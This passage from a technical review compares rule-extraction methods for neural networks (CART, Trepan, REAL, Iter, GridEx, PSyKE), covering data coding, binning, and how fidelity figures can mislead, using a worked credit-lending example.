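Pruning removes branches that fit accidents in recorded data, such as a reliable borrower who falls ill and can't repay. Labels from a network contain fewer accidents, because a network normally gives the same answer every time it receives the same input. With enough data, cross-validation would keep all eight leaves of the credit tree because all eight are right. If the tree is too long to read, the user has to raise α and accept lower fidelity.

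### What CART misses without queries

CART uses only the examples it is given and never queries the network itself, so its deeper tests are based on few cases. With 100 past applicants, each row of the eight-leaf table is based on about 25 people. Neighboring incomes in that group are about 4 apart, so a cutoff midway between two of them will typically be off by about 2. Trepan avoids this shortage by generating more inputs at each node.

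Regions without any data are a more serious problem. Suppose nobody in the lender's files who lacks both a home and a job has an income above 70, and the network refused all of these people. CART would create a leaf that refuses everyone without a home or a job, whatever their income. The tree would agree with the network about every past applicant and still be wrong about the first such applicant with an income of 85. GridEx would at least have no rule for this person if they fell in an empty cell, whereas CART's tree always gives an answer and doesn't show whether that answer has been tested.

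Categories can be missing at a node in the same way. *Random Forests, Decision Trees, and Categorical Predictors* (Au, 2017) calls this the "absent levels" problem. If no applicant in the third housing class reaches a node that separates owners from tenants, the data don't determine which branch an applicant in that class should take. The program has to follow some convention, although the network would have given a definite answer.

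Being able to group categories freely also makes CART more likely to find patterns that aren't there. cakedev0 (2025), who drafted categorical splits for scikit-learn in *Add categorical support for DecisionTree*, simulated 1,000 data sets with 1,000 rows each. The output depended weakly on a continuous feature and not at all on a feature with 64 categories. CART still chose the irrelevant feature for its first split in 568 of the 1,000 trials, but never did so when it treated the category codes as ordinary numbers. With only about 16 rows per category, some categories have high averages by luck, and sorting by average puts all of these on the same side of the split. A lender whose table included postcodes could get a tree that splits on them even if the network ignored them.

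CART chooses one test at a time, without considering which tests could follow. If a network approved people who had either a home or a job but not both, and all four combinations were equally common, testing either feature alone would not reduce the impurity. A version of CART that stops when no test reduces the impurity would leave a single leaf, although a tree with four leaves would describe the network exactly.

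Much of this is avoidable, because the network can label any number of new inputs. Duch, in *Decision tree methods of knowledge extraction*, describes ANN-DT, a 1999 method by Schmitz, Aldrich and Gouws that generates extra inputs close to the training data and has the network label them. It then grows a tree using CART's criteria or a related measure. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) instead generates new inputs for each branch as the tree grows.

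The extra inputs help only in the regions where someone chooses to place them. Inputs close to past applicants would make the cutoffs at 40 and 60 more precise, but might never include an unemployed tenant with an income of 85. Inputs spread evenly over the input space would include such a tenant but, as with Trepan, the tree would use some of its tests on people who will never apply.

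## Are the input limits in the algorithms or in the coding of the data?

Trepan and CART can both use income as a number and housing as a category, but someone who looks them up, or installs a program that runs them, may find otherwise. The table compares what each method's own steps can use with two later accounts: the review by Ciatto and colleagues, and *On the Design of PSyKE* (Sabbatini, Ciatto and colleagues, 2021), which describes the software library PSyKE.

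| Method | The method itself | Ciatto and colleagues | PSyKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL | Binary | Binary | One-hot columns |
| Trepan | Binary, categorical, continuous | Binary | One-hot columns |
| Iter | Continuous | Continuous | Continuous |
| GridEx | Continuous | Continuous | Continuous |
| CART | Binary, categorical, ordinal, continuous | Discrete, continuous | Continuous or one-hot columns |

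The accounts agree on the input limits of REAL, Iter and GridEx, which come from how the algorithms generalise. They disagree about Trepan and partly about CART, and for both, the narrower limit comes from a program that implements the algorithm.

### Why the accounts of Trepan disagree

Sabbatini and colleagues write that Trepan, like REAL, can't be applied to real-valued features. Craven and Shavlik's 1996 paper contradicts this, since it describes thresholds on continuous features and reports a test of Trepan on heart-disease data that include continuous features.

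The review's label is harder to explain, because Ciatto and colleagues say they classified inputs as each method's authors describe them. The label most likely describes PSyKE's version of Trepan. Three of the review's authors also designed PSyKE, which the review lists as one of two programs that run Trepan. The label also doesn't fit the review's own scheme, which counts a method as accepting both discrete and continuous features if it re-codes the features itself, as Trepan does at every node. The review even gives this broader label to a 2005 method by Torres and Rocco that uses a Trepan-based approach on support vector machines.

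Another program, akhan390's *trepan_python*, has the opposite limit. It lists discrete features and m-of-n tests as still to be added. Users could therefore conclude that Trepan needs yes-or-no features or that it needs continuous ones, depending on which program they used.

PSyKE's version of CART reads its rules from a tree built by a general machine-learning library, so it inherits that library's limits. Other libraries have fewer limits. Orange, for example, can split directly on a categorical feature, either by giving each value its own branch or by grouping the values into two sets.

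### How PSyKE prepares the data

A user gives PSyKE (Platform for Symbolic Knowledge Extraction) a trained predictor, the data it learned from, and a schema listing each feature's name and kind. PSyKE returns rules in Prolog, a logic programming language, so a person can read them and a computer can run them. Calegari and Sabbatini (2023) explain in *The PSyKE Technology for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the schema lets an algorithm take the kinds of feature into account. PSyKE also includes tools that re-code the data for algorithms with narrower requirements.

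Re-coding a continuous feature takes two steps. The first, *discretisation* or binning, cuts its range into intervals. The second gives each interval a one-hot column. Ciatto and colleagues recommend these two steps, in this order, and correctly say that they can always be applied, but the result may be a poor description of the network.

### What binning costs

Suppose the lender sorts incomes into four equal bins, with cuts at 25, 50 and 75. A surrogate that sees only the bin must give the same answer to everyone in it who has the same housing and employment. The best it can do is to follow the majority:

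| Applicant | Share of applicants | Bin where the network's answer changes | Best single answer | Incomes it gets wrong | Fidelity lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns a home and is employed | 25% | 25 to 50 | Refuse | 40 to 50 | 2.5 points |
| Has one of the two | 50% | 50 to 75 | Approve | 50 to 60 | 5 points |
| Has neither | 25% | 75 to 100 | Approve | 75 to 80 | 1.25 points |

The losses add up to 8.75 points, so no surrogate whose inputs are these bins can exceed 91.25% fidelity, whichever algorithm builds it. Cuts at 40, 60 and 80 allow 100%. A single cut at 60 allows 90%, almost as much as the three badly placed cuts that produce these bins.

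Adding bins doesn't always help:

| Number of equal bins | Highest possible fidelity |
|---|---|
| 2 | 87.50% |
| 3 | 91.67% |
| 4 | 91.25% |
| 5 | 100% |
| 6 | 94.17% |
| 8 | 96.88% |
| 10 | 100% |

Four bins are slightly worse than three, and six are worse than five, because the result depends on how close the cuts fall to 40, 60 and 80. A user who doesn't know where the network's answers change can't tell which number of bins will work well.

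### Using the outputs to choose the cuts

*Supervised discretisation* chooses cuts by looking at the outputs as well as the feature. PSyKE's default method works as follows:

1. For each class, calculate the feature's average and standard deviation.
2. Start an interval at each class's average.
3. Widen each interval on both sides by the standard deviation of its class.
4. If two intervals would overlap, let them meet halfway between their current ends. Stop at the smallest and largest values of the feature.
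5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the intervals cover the whole range.

In the credit network, refused applicants have an average income of 31.7 (standard deviation 19.9), compared with 77.5 (standard deviation 15.1) for approved applicants. After one round, the intervals run from 11.7 to 51.6 for refused applicants and from 62.4 to 92.6 for approved applicants. Another round would make them overlap, so the boundary between them is set at 57. This single cut limits any surrogate to about 89% fidelity, which is lower than the limit with four equal bins that ignore the outputs.

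The method gives each class one interval, so a network with two possible answers gets one cut per feature, however often its behaviour changes. This works better for the example Sabbatini and colleagues use, measurements of 150 iris flowers from three species, because petal size tends to differ between species and one interval per species is a reasonable summary.

Another approach is to grow a small decision tree on one feature and use its thresholds as the cuts. The software package *Discrust* does this for yes-or-no outcomes. With the credit network's answers as the outcome, the approval rate depends on income like this:

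| Income | Share approved |
|---|---|
| Below 40 | 0% |
| 40 to 60 | 25% |
| 60 to 80 | 75% |
| 80 or more | 100% |

A tree that uses CART's impurity measure cuts first at 60, then at 40 and 80. Further cuts on income would not reduce impurity, so the tree makes only the three cuts that allow 100% fidelity.

The answers used to grow the tree have to come from the network. Suppose again that the applicants who would repay are exactly those with incomes of at least 60. A tree grown on repayment records would cut only at 60, which limits its fidelity to the network to 90%. It would predict repayment perfectly but miss two of the network's three thresholds.

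Even with the right answers, looking at one feature at a time can miss a cut. Suppose a network approves homeowners with incomes above 50 and non-owners with incomes below 50. If half the applicants at each income level own a home, the approval rate is 50% at every income. Looking at income alone then doesn't reveal the cut at 50, which any description of this network needs.

### Re-coding before or after training

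The lender could bin the incomes before training the network or only when extracting rules. The example in the library's documentation on PyPI, *PSyKE*, bins the iris measurements before training. The predictor then treats all values in a bin alike, so the bins no longer limit fidelity. But anyone who already has a network trained on exact measurements would have to train a new one on binned data, and the rules would explain the new network rather than the original.

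Sabbatini and colleagues describe the same order of steps in their 2021 paper, which affects how to read its results. REAL's rules agreed with a neural network on 95% of test flowers, and Trepan's on 99%. With four measurements and three intervals for each, a predictor trained on binned data can receive only 3⁴ = 81 different inputs. Imitating it is much easier than imitating a network that responds to every millimetre, so the figures are weak evidence of how well REAL and Trepan would describe such a network.

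Binning before training doesn't necessarily make predictions worse. In the same paper, decision trees classified 92% of test flowers correctly from the original measurements and 96% from the binned ones, averaged over 25 random divisions of the data. With 75 test flowers, the difference is three flowers. The improvement may also be partly artificial, because the paper describes binning the data before setting test flowers aside, so the species of the test flowers would have helped to place the cuts.

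If the network already exists and takes income as a number, the bins cause trouble whenever an algorithm queries it. The network needs a single income, so to ask about "income from 50 to 75, employed, not an owner", the program has to choose one. If it always chooses the midpoint, 62.5, the network always approves. A rule that approves this whole group then looks perfect, although the network refuses the 40% of them who earn less than 60.

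Choosing a random income from the bin would reveal the problem, but the network would then approve the same coded applicant on one query and refuse them on the next. REAL would have no valid rule to start from, because neither "approve" nor "refuse" holds for every income in the bin.

### One column per bin or one per threshold

Even with the best cuts, the lender has to decide how to code the bins as yes-or-no columns. One-hot coding gives each bin its own column. The alternative is to give each threshold a column that is 1 for every income at or above that threshold.

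| | One column per bin | One column per threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Columns | 0 to 40, 40 to 60, 60 to 80, 80 to 100 | At least 40, at least 60, at least 80 |
| Income of 65 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Impossible codes if a program draws each column independently | 56% | 28% |
| Can one m-of-n rule describe the credit network? | No | Yes |

The threshold columns keep the order of the incomes, because a higher income passes more thresholds. They also let Trepan build the exact 3-of-5 rule, which it can't build from income as a number. Here re-coding improves the description by replacing a three-test tree with a single rule.

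The one-hot columns lose the order of the income bins, and no m-of-n rule can restore it. In the credit network, an income of 80 or more must add at least three points more than an income below 40, because a home and a job together must not make up for the lower income. With one-hot columns, a rule can add one point for being in the top bin and one for not being in the bottom bin, a difference of only two. Conjunctive rules don't have this problem, because they can express "at least 60" as "not in 0 to 40 and not in 40 to 60".

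PSyKE can produce m-of-n rules, but its standard data preparation creates one column per bin, so a user who wants the 3-of-5 rule would have to create the threshold columns first.

### Queries about applicants who can't exist

The housing categories have no order, so threshold columns can't be used and one-hot coding is the natural choice. Trepan draws each feature's value separately, which works if the program treats housing as one feature with three values, but not if it treats the three columns as unrelated features with two values each.

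Half the applicants own their home, a quarter rent and a quarter fall under "other". If a program draws the three columns independently, the chance of exactly one 1 is

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac34+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac34+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac{15}{32}$$

The other 17 of the 32 queries are about impossible applicants. Nine have no type of housing, and eight have two or three types at once.

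For the credit network, these queries are mostly wasted. Its formula uses only the "own" column, so it treats someone who both owns and rents like any other owner. A larger network may behave unpredictably, because its training didn't determine its response to such codes. Trepan would still count disagreements between its tree and the network on these codes when deciding which leaf to expand, and could use up tests on impossible cases.

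The share of independently drawn inputs that are valid falls quickly as categorical features are added. For one feature with four equally common categories, 42% of independently drawn codes are valid. With five such features, only 1.3% of inputs are valid. Craven and Shavlik's promoter problem has 57 features, each a DNA position holding one of four letters. If the letters were equally common and a program drew all 228 one-hot columns independently, fewer than one generated sequence in 10²¹ would be valid.

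The obvious repair, discarding the impossible inputs, distorts the sample. Of the 32 cases, 15 are valid: nine owners, three tenants and three in the third class. Owners therefore make up 60% of the remaining applicants instead of 50%. In general, discarding inputs this way favours common categories over rare ones.

Generating the original features first and coding them afterwards is better. The program draws one type of housing with the right frequency, then fills in the three columns. It also draws an income, then works out which thresholds that income passes. Every generated code is then valid, and each feature keeps its real distribution. The program only needs a record of which columns belong together. The original form of Trepan has this record as long as the user declares housing as a single categorical feature.

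Methods that prove rules from the weights need a different safeguard, because they don't generate inputs one by one. Thrun's validity-interval analysis can include linear constraints on the inputs, so a user could add

own + rent + other = 1.

This excludes applicants with no housing type or with two complete ones. It still allows an applicant who is half owner and half tenant, so the analysis may fail to confirm a rule that holds for all real applicants.

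### What one-hot coding does to boxes

Iter and GridEx can run on one-hot columns, because 0 and 1 are numbers. If GridEx halves all five columns of the credit data (income, three for housing and one for employment), it gets 2⁵ = 32 boxes. Only 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 of them can hold a real applicant. GridEx discards the other 20, since they contain no training data.

GridEx can merge two of the 12 remaining boxes only if they share a whole side, which here means that they differ in just one column. Tenants are coded as (0, 1, 0) and the third class as (0, 0, 1), so they differ in two. GridEx therefore can't merge them and has to write separate rules for each, although the credit network treats them identically. For the same reason, it can't merge any two categories in a one-hot code.

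Leaving out a column changes which categories are neighbours. Without the "other" column, tenants become (0, 1) and the third category becomes (0, 0), so GridEx can merge them. If the lender leaves out "own" instead, tenants are (1, 0) and the third category is (0, 1), and the two are separate again. The length of the rule list would then depend on which column the lender dropped.

GridEx also adds random inputs to each box, and these include fractions. In the box for employed owners, the "own" and "employed" columns both run from 0.5 to 1, so the random inputs average 0.75 in each. If the network returns its score, the random inputs will score 0.5 less on average than real employed owners with the same incomes. The more random inputs GridEx uses, the less accurate its rule will be for real people.

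Coding housing as 1, 2 and 3 avoids the impossible combinations but brings back the false order. A tree can separate owners from everyone else with one threshold if they are coded as 1 or 3, but needs two if they are coded as 2, as they are in two of the six possible numberings. Ciatto and colleagues call discrete features a particular case of continuous ones. That is harmless for ordinal features but hides this problem for unordered categories.

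### Translating the rules back

A rule about coded columns is hard to read, so the program should express it in terms of the original features. PSyKE keeps a record that links each new column to its feature and to the condition it stands for. Suppose the lender uses one-hot columns for both income and housing, and an algorithm produces this rule:

if income is not in 0 to 40 and not in 40 to 60, and housing is not rent and not other, approve.

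To translate it, a program replaces each literal by the values it allows, then keeps only the values that satisfy all the literals about the same feature. The two conditions on income leave incomes of at least 60, and the two on housing leave owners:

if income is at least 60 and the applicant owns a home, approve.

If no value satisfies all the conditions on a feature, the rule describes nobody and the program can delete it.

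PSyKE doesn't always finish this simplification. One of the Trepan rules on PyPI requires a petal length above 3.0 and also between 3.0 and 4.9. The first condition is almost redundant, and probably remains because the tree tested two columns that came from the same measurement.

In an m-of-n rule, conditions that look redundant still count towards the total. Anyone with an income of at least 60 also has an income of at least 40, so a program might delete "at least 40" from the 3-of-5 rule. An employed owner with an income of 45 would then satisfy only two conditions and be wrongly refused. A program can therefore translate the literals of an m-of-n rule one by one, but it can't combine them as it would in a conjunctive rule.

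The outputs must be recorded reliably too. The Trepan rules on PyPI assign flowers with petal lengths from 3.0 to 4.9 to the species virginica and those with longer petals to versicolor. The CART rules that Sabbatini and colleagues printed in 2021 correctly assign the longer petals to virginica and the shorter ones to versicolor. The program probably swapped the names when it turned class numbers back into words. The Trepan rules could still separate the flowers perfectly, but anyone who used them to learn about irises would confuse the two species.

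## How faithful are the extracted rules?

Published fidelity figures for extracted rules range from below 50% to 100%. Much of this variation comes from differences in the data sets, the settings and how researchers calculated fidelity, so the figures don't reliably show which of the five methods is best. None of the comparisons below includes all five, and none tests Trepan against Iter or GridEx.

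### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The newest comparisons mostly test newer methods. *NeuroRule* (2026) describes a method that evolves sets of rules to imitate networks, and tests it on three clinical data sets. The rules were usually slightly less accurate than the network on patients similar to those in the training data, but they were more accurate on patients unlike them, so they must have disagreed with the network on some of those patients.

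*xDNN(ASP)* (2026) compares four extraction methods on five network designs. The networks were more than 95% accurate, and the new method's rules were between 92.6% and 94% accurate. The paper treats this as evidence of high fidelity, but accuracy only limits how often the rules and the network can agree. If a network is right about 95% of inputs and the rules are right about 94%, they could agree on anywhere from 89% to 99% of inputs.

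*NEUROLOGIC* (2025) reports fidelity as well as accuracy. One of its four benchmarks is XOR, where the class depends on an either-or combination of features. C5.0, the successor to C4.5, extracted rules for XOR in a tenth of a second, but they were only about 52% accurate, barely better than chance. CART has the same weakness.

Two of the five methods appear in a larger comparison. Kopanja, Savić and Longo (2025), in *CORTEX*, trained networks on 70% of each of eight data sets, with categorical features in one-hot columns, and repeated the experiment 100 times. They compared Trepan and CART with three older methods (C4.5-PANE, REFNE and RxREN) and with their own method, CORTEX, a decision tree that treats mistakes about rare classes as more costly. These are some of the results for networks with two hidden layers:

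| Data set | Classes | Network accuracy | C4.5-PANE fidelity | Trepan fidelity | CORTEX fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 29 | 26.7% | 86.6% | 48.1% | 84.1% |
| Contraceptive | 3 | 54.0% | 87.1% | 66.9% | 83.6% |
| Credit | 2 | 73.9% | 86.2% | 83.2% | 87.5% |
| Mushroom | 2 | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| Page blocks | 5 | 96.2% | 98.0% | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| Waveform | 3 | 78.9% | 79.4% | 66.7% | 88.8% |
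| Wine | 7 | 48.6% | 93.7% | 83.4% | 85.7% |
| Yeast | 10 | 58.4% | 87.2% | 40.9% | 91.3% |

CORTEX's rule lists were also fairly short. On the credit data it produced 12 rules on average, compared with 205 for C4.5-PANE. RxREN produced only two, but they matched the network's predictions for only 33% of applicants.

CART is missing from the table because its fidelity was 100% on every data set in every run. Kopanja and colleagues built the surrogates from the test data, labelled by the network, and seem to have measured fidelity on the same data. An unpruned tree can keep splitting until it has memorised every label, so a perfect score on that data is weak evidence of fidelity on new inputs. CART's accuracy also matched the network's to three decimal places on all eight data sets, as it would if the tree had memorised the network's outputs. The other methods' figures may be too high for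 the same reason.

Trepan's rule counts look like a mistake. Its reported average on the credit data is 1,515 rules, although the surrogates were built from only 300 applicants. The averages rise from 1,505 on the first data set to 1,530 on the last, each with a standard deviation of about 885. A counter that wasn't reset between runs would produce this pattern. If that is the explanation, Trepan's trees had between about two and six rules. That would also explain their low fidelity on the yeast data, because a tree with three leaves can predict at most three of the ten classes. Kopanja and colleagues rank Trepan last for the number of rules, probably wrongly.

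### Four studies of the same flowers

The researchers behind PSyKE and CReEPy have compared the five methods most often, usually on the 150 iris flowers. They explained neural networks in some experiments and *nearest-neighbour classifiers* in others. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a flower the most common species among the flowers most similar to it. The table shows fidelity, with accuracy in brackets:

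| Study | Model explained | REAL | Trepan | Iter | GridEx | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabbatini and colleagues, 2021 | Network | 95% (95%) | 99% (92%) | – | – | – |
| Sabbatini and colleagues, 2021 | 5 neighbours | 98% (95%) | 96% (96%) | – | – | – |
| Calegari and Sabbatini, 2023 | Network | – | – | 79% (80%) | 96% (94%) | 93% (95%) |
| Sabbatini and colleagues, 2023 | 9 neighbours | – | – | 97% (94%) | 97% (94%) | 95% (95%) |
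| Sabbatini and Calegari, 2024 | 7 neighbours | 97% (94%) | – | 97% (94%) | 94% (97%) | 97% (94%) |

The last row contains *F1 scores* instead of simple percentages of agreement. For each species, the F1 score combines two shares: of the flowers the rules label as that species, the share the model labels the same way, and of the flowers the model labels as that species, the share the rules label the same way.

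Most of these rule lists have three rules, one per species. Iter's list for the network has five and is the least faithful in the table. The other differences in faithfulness are small and inconsistent. Trepan is more faithful than REAL on the network but less faithful on the nearest-neighbour classifier. With 75 test flowers, the gap between 95% and 97% in the 2023 study of a nearest-neighbour classifier with nine neighbours is about two flowers.

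A method's settings can affect fidelity more than the choice of method. In that study, Iter's fidelity was 97% when its strips were 7% of each feature's range, but 87% when they were 10%. GridEx reached 97% when it cut the most important feature into eight parts and 90% when it used five or ten. With another combination of settings, GridEx produced 11 rules with 69% fidelity. Sabbatini and colleagues picked the settings that did best on the test flowers, so the scores in the table are probably somewhat too high.

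The iris dataset is also too easy to test extraction properly. Calegari and Sabbatini applied GridEx to a neural network, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a decision tree. Its fidelity was 96% for all three models, compared with 93% for CART. Two cutoffs on petal size separate the species fairly well, so similar rules will fit any good model, however it works.

Harder data sets with numerical outputs don't produce a clear winner either. Sabbatini and Calegari compared GridEx and CART on six of them, with four or five rules each. GridEx's rules were closer to the model on three data sets, CART's on two, and they tied on one. On one data set, the model's predictions were off by 1.5 on average, but the rules from all four methods tested (GridEx, CART, CReEPy and GridREx) differed from the model's predictions by more than 24, so they would badly mislead anyone who used them to explain the model.

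In the GridEx paper, GridEx imitated a network more closely than Iter did on the power plant data. Calegari and Sabbatini later got a different result on the same data. When they explained a predictor that averages the three nearest neighbours, Iter's average error was 3.78, CART's 3.90 and GridEx's 4.63. Iter also had the smallest error of the three methods on the other two models they tested, yet they write that GridEx and CART outperformed Iter. Iter used many more rules, 22 against GridEx's 5 in the nearest-neighbour case, so neither result settles which method is better for rule lists of equal length.

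### Artificial inputs on thirty data sets

Several extraction methods, including Trepan, query the network about artificial inputs. *Pedagogical Rule Extraction to Learn Interpretable Models* (Arzamasov, Jochum and Böhm, 2021) tests whether such inputs lead to better rules. It lists 21 earlier pedagogical methods and reports that only three had been compared with another pedagogical method, in each case Trepan.

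Their experiment had four steps:

1. Train an accurate but unreadable model on 100 or 400 examples.
2. Generate artificial inputs and label them with that model.
3. Train a readable model on the original and artificial examples together.
4. Compare it with a readable model trained on the original examples alone.

The experiments used 30 data sets, with 25 splits of each and up to about 100,000 generated inputs for each tree. The readable models included CART trees, rule lists, and single rules that pick out a group with an unusual share of one class.

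Trepan generates inputs by drawing each feature separately from a smoothed distribution. With 400 training examples, this method tended to produce less accurate trees than the original data alone when the trees had at most eight leaves or when cross-validation chose their size. Drawing every feature evenly across its range had the same effect. Both methods can help trees of unlimited size, but such trees are hard to read, and they are easier to improve because they tend to overfit.

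Methods that stay close to whole examples did better. One slightly and randomly changes every feature of an existing example, so a generated applicant has roughly the same combination of features as a real one. With a random forest as the unreadable model and 400 examples, this method made trees whose size was tuned more accurate in 479 of 750 runs and less accurate in 207. It also improved fidelity. Craven's telephone-fault experiment had given a similar result.

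Rules trained with real, unlabeled inputs tended to be more accurate than rules trained with the best artificial inputs, even though there were fewer real inputs. A lender with a file of old applications should therefore probably use those for queries before generating artificial ones.

The study provides less evidence about neural networks and about data that mixes numeric and categorical features. Arzamasov and colleagues explained random forests and boosted trees, which combine many decision trees. These models divide the input space with straight cuts, as CART does, so they may be easier for CART to imitate than a network with curved boundaries. The researchers also removed all categorical features and all features with fewer than 20 different values. Some of the generators that did well wouldn't work on such features without changes. One of them picks a point between two similar examples,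 but the point halfway between an owner coded (1, 0, 0) and a tenant coded (0, 1, 0) is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which doesn't match any category.

### Does the kind of input affect fidelity?

These studies can't show how the kind of input affects faithfulness, because other properties of the data change along with it. Kopanja and colleagues found that Trepan matched the network on 98.8% of mushrooms, whose features are all categorical, and on only 40.9% of yeast proteins, whose features are numeric. But the mushroom data also have just two classes, which are easy to separate, while the yeast data have ten that are hard to separate.

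The pairs of methods that researchers have compared on the same model are also incomplete:

| Methods | What the comparisons cover |
|---|---|
| REAL and Trepan | Iris flowers with binned measurements |
| Trepan and CART | Eight data sets with one-hot columns, but CART's scores are uninformative |
| Iter, GridEx and CART | Several data sets with continuous features, including tests on networks |
| REAL with Iter, GridEx or CART | One nearest-neighbour classifier for iris flowers |
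| Trepan with Iter or GridEx | No comparison |

In the 2024 iris study, REAL had to use binned measurements, while Iter, GridEx and CART could use exact ones. REAL still matched the best score of the other three, so binning evidently did little harm. But a few well-placed cuts are enough to tell these flowers apart, and badly placed cuts can do much more damage, as with the credit network.

A better experiment would change only the coding and keep the network and extraction method fixed. Trepan and CART are suitable because they accept either form. A researcher could train one network on mixed features, give CART the incomes first as numbers and then as bins, limit both trees to the same number of leaves, and compare their fidelity on new applicants. The network should stay the same because its complexity also affects fidelity. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports that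 ordinary trees fitted around single inputs became much less faithful as the networks grew more complex.

### How a fidelity figure can mislead

Suppose the lender has a second network that picks out possible fraud. Among 1,000 applicants, it flags 20. Three surrogates imitate it:

- A never flags anyone.
- B flags 16 of the 20, along with 30 applicants whom the network doesn't flag.
- C is a list of rules that covers 800 applicants and correctly leaves them all unflagged. No rule covers the other 200, who include all 20 flagged applicants.

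| Surrogate | Fidelity on covered applicants | Fidelity on all applicants | Flagged applicants found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98.0% | 98.0% | 0 of 20 |
| B | 96.6% | 96.6% | 16 of 20 |
| C | 100% | 80.0% | 0 of 20 |

Only surrogate B gives any information about which applicants the network flags. However, A has higher fidelity than B, and C has the highest of the three when fidelity is measured only on covered applicants.

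Measuring fidelity separately for each class and averaging the results gives A only 50%, because it agrees with the network on all unflagged applicants and none of the flagged ones. B averages 88%. Arzamasov and colleagues instead take a rule's overall fidelity and subtract that of a model that always gives the most common answer. A model that refused everyone would agree with the original credit network on 60% of applicants, so the crude rule "approve if income is at least 60" scores only 30 points despite its 90% fidelity.

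CORTEX deals with rare classes while it builds the tree. The cost of mistaking class *i* for class *j* is

$$C_{ij} = \frac{N_i + N_j}{N_i}$$

where $N_i$ and $N_j$ are the numbers of examples in the two classes. In the fraud example, missing a flagged applicant costs 1,000/20 = 50, while flagging someone wrongly costs 1,000/980, or about 1.02. CORTEX would therefore label a leaf "flag" if more than 2% of the applicants there were flagged. It would find more of the rare cases but also raise more false alarms, so its overall fidelity could fall.

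Uncovered inputs are a problem in practice too. In Kopanja and colleagues' experiment, REFNE, which allows at most three features in a rule, produced an average of 3,893 rules for the waveform data, but together they covered only 1.4% of inputs. For the page-block data, its rules covered 35.3% of inputs and agreed with the network on about 97% of those. Their fidelity was 34.3% because the experiment counted uncovered inputs as disagreements, but a paper could instead report the 97% as fidelity.

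Wurm's test for completeness is stricter and doesn't depend on a sample. A set of rules is *exhaustive* if, for every possible input, at most one output is compatible with all of them. The four approval rules for the credit network fail this test unless someone adds "otherwise, refuse". Without that line, a network that approved an unemployed tenant with an income of 30 would satisfy all four.

The choice of test inputs can also change the figure, as it would for the crude income rule. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict Californian house prices, using only data from the middle 80% of the income range, and imitated it with a linear formula. The formula's R² against the network was about 0.65 both in that range and among the richest tenth, but only 0.29 among the poorest tenth, a drop that tests on the first two groups would not have revealed.

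### Should one explain a network or replace it?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin objects to the whole approach. If a surrogate agrees with a network 90% of the time, it gives a wrong account of the other 10% of decisions, so people can't trust its explanations. If it always agreed, it could replace the network. Rudin concludes that, for important decisions, people should use a readable model from the start.

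A lender that explained its decisions with the crude income rule would tell an employed owner with an income of 45 that approval requires an income of 60, although the network has just approved them. The lender could detect this error by running both models on the same applicant, because their decisions would differ. But the rule can give a wrong reason even when the decisions match. Both models refuse an unemployed tenant with an income of 50, and the lender would tell them that an income of 60 is enough, when the network would require 80.

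Defenders of extraction reply that readable models often predict less well. Calegari and Sabbatini argue that using only readable models rules out the most effective algorithms, including neural networks. Rudin disputes that this trade-off generally exists, especially for tabular data with meaningful features. Craven's experiments don't settle this disagreement, because he chose problems on which networks did better.

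Arzamasov and colleagues add that an accurate readable model tends to need a lot of data, which is often unavailable. They therefore train an unreadable model first, use it to label more examples, and keep only the readable model trained on them. This is compatible with Rudin's advice, because the rules themselves make the decisions. Their fidelity to the discarded model hardly matters as long as they are accurate. In *NeuroRule*'s experiments, rules that imitated a network were also usually more accurate than rules evolved directly from the data. But imitating a network doesn't always help. Eshbaugh's formula for insurance costs was less accurate than one fitted directly to the costs.

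A regulator or customer who wants to examine a network that someone else already uses also can't replace it. Extracted rules may reveal differences between networks that their accuracy doesn't show. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols for Enhanced Interpretability* (Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues, 2024) describes two networks trained to predict diabetes. One learned only from patient data, while the other's training also gave extra weight to patients whom a simple medical protocol classifies correctly. The protocol predicts diabetes for people with a body mass index of at least 30 and a glucose level of at least 126, and good health for those with an index of at most 25 and a level of at most 100.

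The two networks had almost the same accuracy, 76.2% and 76.5%. Sirocchi and colleagues used CART to extract between 2 and 12 rules from each. The rules from the second network were consistently closer to the protocol, even among patients whom both networks and the protocol classified correctly. The rules agreed with their networks on more than 85% of patients, but not all, so some of the difference could come from imperfect imitation. The networks' own predictions support the finding more directly. Of the patients whom the protocol classified correctly, the first network got 90% right and the second 97%.

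A surrogate that always agrees with the original model would avoid Rudin's complaint about wrong explanations. Vidal and Ferry describe a 2020 method by Vidal and Schiffer that turns a random forest or boosted trees into the smallest single tree with exactly the same outputs. That tree may still be too large to read. Even checking whether a given tree matches a given forest is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

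Vidal and Ferry also discuss hybrid models, which use a readable model for some inputs and an unreadable one for the rest. The lender could refuse everyone with an income below 40, approve everyone with an income of at least 80, and leave the others to the network. The decisions would stay the same, and 60% of applicants would get an explanation that is always correct.

### Matching outputs without matching the computation

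Even perfect fidelity would show only that the rules give the same answers as the network, not that the network reaches them in the same way. The 3-of-5 rule gives the same decision as the credit network for every applicant, but the network multiplies income by 0.05 and adds the result to other numbers, while the rule counts how many conditions are true. This difference doesn't matter for predicting decisions, but it does for someone who wants to change the network's weights or find out which of its units responds to income.

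The iris experiments in Sabbatini and colleagues' 2021 paper give a clearer example. REAL extracted rules that use only petal width, while Trepan extracted rules that use both petal width and petal length. Both sets imitate a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares flowers on all four measurements. The rules are useful summaries of its answers because the measurements tend to vary together. But it would be wrong to conclude from REAL's rules that the classifier ignores petal length.

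Decompositional methods look inside the network, so they have a better chance of describing its computation, although many of them also simplify what they find. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) argues that rules extracted after training always leave some gap in fidelity. The 3-of-5 rule is an exception, but the claim is true of most of the results above. The paper's alternative works only for networks designed so that their units can correspond to operations in a many-valued logic, in which statements can be partly true. If every unit meets the necessary condition after training, one can read an exact logical formula from the network; otherwise, the formula is an approximation with a measurable error.

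## How do the methods cope with many features and large networks?

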